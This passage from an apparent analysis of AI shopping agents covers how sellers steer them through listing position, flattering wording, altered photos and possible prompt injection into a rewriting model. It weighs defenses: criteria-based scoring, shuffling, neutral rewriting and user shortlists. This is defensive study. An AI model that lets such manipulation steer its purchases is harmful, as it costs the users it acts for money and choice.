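Piet and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim protection by design only against attacks that take control of the agent, not against those that only change the outcome of its task. They also exclude ordinary misleading content, such as positive reviews of the second-best headphones in the user's price range, because it could fool a person too. They treat the website's owner as trusted, so their design doesn't address a shop that arranges its own results to favour certain products.

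### Choosing by stated criteria

The speaker program would be much harder to steer if ordinary code made the choice in step 2. The user would state what matters, such as battery life, rating and total price, and the code would compare those fields for every listing. Let $x_j$ be the values in those fields for listing $j$, and let $s$ be a score based on the user's criteria. The program picks

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, s(x_j)$$

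The formula doesn't use the description, photo or position, so changing them can't change the result. If several speakers tie, the program can choose one at random, so that optimising the listing doesn't help a seller win the tie.

There appears to be no published test of this method on a manipulated shop. The closest evidence comes from Louck and colleagues, who found that false statements about a rival rarely changed a model's choice when the model chose by displayed star ratings.

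In CAVEAT, agents with clear criteria often stopped looking before they found the best product, so giving the criteria to an agent that still browses the shop isn't enough. Code that compares prices would first have to retrieve all the matching products, including those on later pages of results, and add every compulsory fee.

Sellers also supply much of the structured data. A false battery life would go straight into the score, and fake reviews could raise a rating. In the *Toolflation* market, some seller agents claimed features that their tools didn't have, and they could have made the same claims just as easily in structured fields. Someone still has to check such claims, though a shop or regulator can do that more easily than it can judge whether a sentence is too persuasive.

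The method also depends on the user knowing what they want. Few shops have a reliable field for sound quality, and a request for "a good speaker" doesn't give the agent a way to score the speakers. The agent could ask a question or two first. It should also ask which preference matters more, since in CAVEAT an agent prioritised whichever preference the user mentioned first.

### Shuffling the listings

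Software between the shop and the agent could put the listings in random order before the model sees them. If there are eight positions, a listing's selection rate becomes the average over all of them:

$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} P(j \mid \text{position } k)$$

Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left of eight identical listings 37% of the time. Shuffling would give each listing 12.5% of the picks, so a seller would gain nothing by paying for the top-left spot. Allouah and colleagues shuffled listings to measure the bias, but the bias studies described earlier don't report shuffling as a remedy. They did test telling agents to ignore position, which made little difference.

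Shuffling makes the process fairer to sellers but doesn't necessarily improve any one purchase, because the agent may still choose a speaker for its place on the page. Running the agent several times with different orders and taking the most common choice would reduce this effect, at several times the cost. Unfortunately, it would also strengthen any bias that doesn't depend on order. If a reworded listing wins 71% of individual runs and the runs are independent, it wins a majority of five runs with probability

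$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.71)^i(0.29)^{5-i} \approx 0.85$$

Repeated runs help with position bias but make optimised wording more effective. Altered photos can still work when the order changes, as WebMirage's did. Shuffling the first page of results also can't bring forward a better product from page four.

### Removing sales language and altering photos

A separate model could also rewrite every listing in the same plain style before the agent chooses. It would delete superlatives and present comparable facts in the same form. For example, "nine in ten buyers keep it" and "one in ten buyers returns it" would both become a return rate of 10%. GPT-4o gave up as much as $29 for the more flattering wording of that fact, so the potential benefit is large.

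No published test appears to measure how much rewriting product listings reduces steering in a shop. When told to look for one suspect listing, GPT-4.1 nearly always spotted the one with an added superlative, which is the crudest form of steering. Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS) produces subtler descriptions that state accurate facts in well-chosen words. Rewriting these plainly might remove the effect of the wording, but it would keep the seller's selection of facts.

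Irrelevant reviews can help a product even when they criticise it, so rewriting them in neutral language wouldn't be enough. The rewriting model would have to remove them, which means deciding what is relevant to the user. It might also delete something useful, such as an honest expert recommendation. Because the model reads untrusted text, an attacker could target it with an injection, so it should have no tools and be able to return only a few fixed fields.

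Compressing, blurring or adding noise to photos gave modest protection in the tests described earlier. Noise strong enough to halve WebMirage's success rate also made agents worse at ordinary tasks, and attackers can account for compression when they design an attack.

It would often be simpler not to show the agent photos when the user's request has nothing to do with appearance. That would stop any attack that depends on pixels, and someone who cares only about battery life would lose nothing. But most of the effect of CPS on GPT-4.1 would remain, because the new text worked almost as well without the new photo.

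### Showing the user a shortlist

The agent could show the user three speakers, with full prices and main features, instead of buying one itself. The user might then notice that one costs $17 more than another with the same specifications. Delegating would still save the user some work, since they would compare three products instead of eight or 800.

Steering would also bias an agent's shortlist, but it would affect rivals less than when the agent makes a single choice. Suppose seven speakers are equally attractive to the agent and an edited one wins 71% of single choices. Suppose also that the agent fills the shortlist by choosing one speaker at a time from those left, with the same relative preferences.

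| | Single choice | Shortlist of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular rival appears, no manipulation | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Chance that a particular rival appears, one listing edited | 4.1% | 29% |
| Chance that the edited listing appears | 71% | 98% |

The edited speaker is almost always on the list, but it takes only one of the three places. If one rival is clearly the best value, the user's chance of seeing it falls by less than a quarter, compared with two thirds when the agent picks only one product. The calculation leaves out platforms that favour many products at once and could fill all three places with them.

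Nobody appears to have tested whether shortlists lead to better purchases from manipulated shops. They would work only if people chose better than agents do, and people respond to sales nudges too, as Cherep and colleagues' small human sample did. A shortlist that repeated the sellers' descriptions and badges would expose the user to the same persuasion, so shortlists should show plain facts in a random order.
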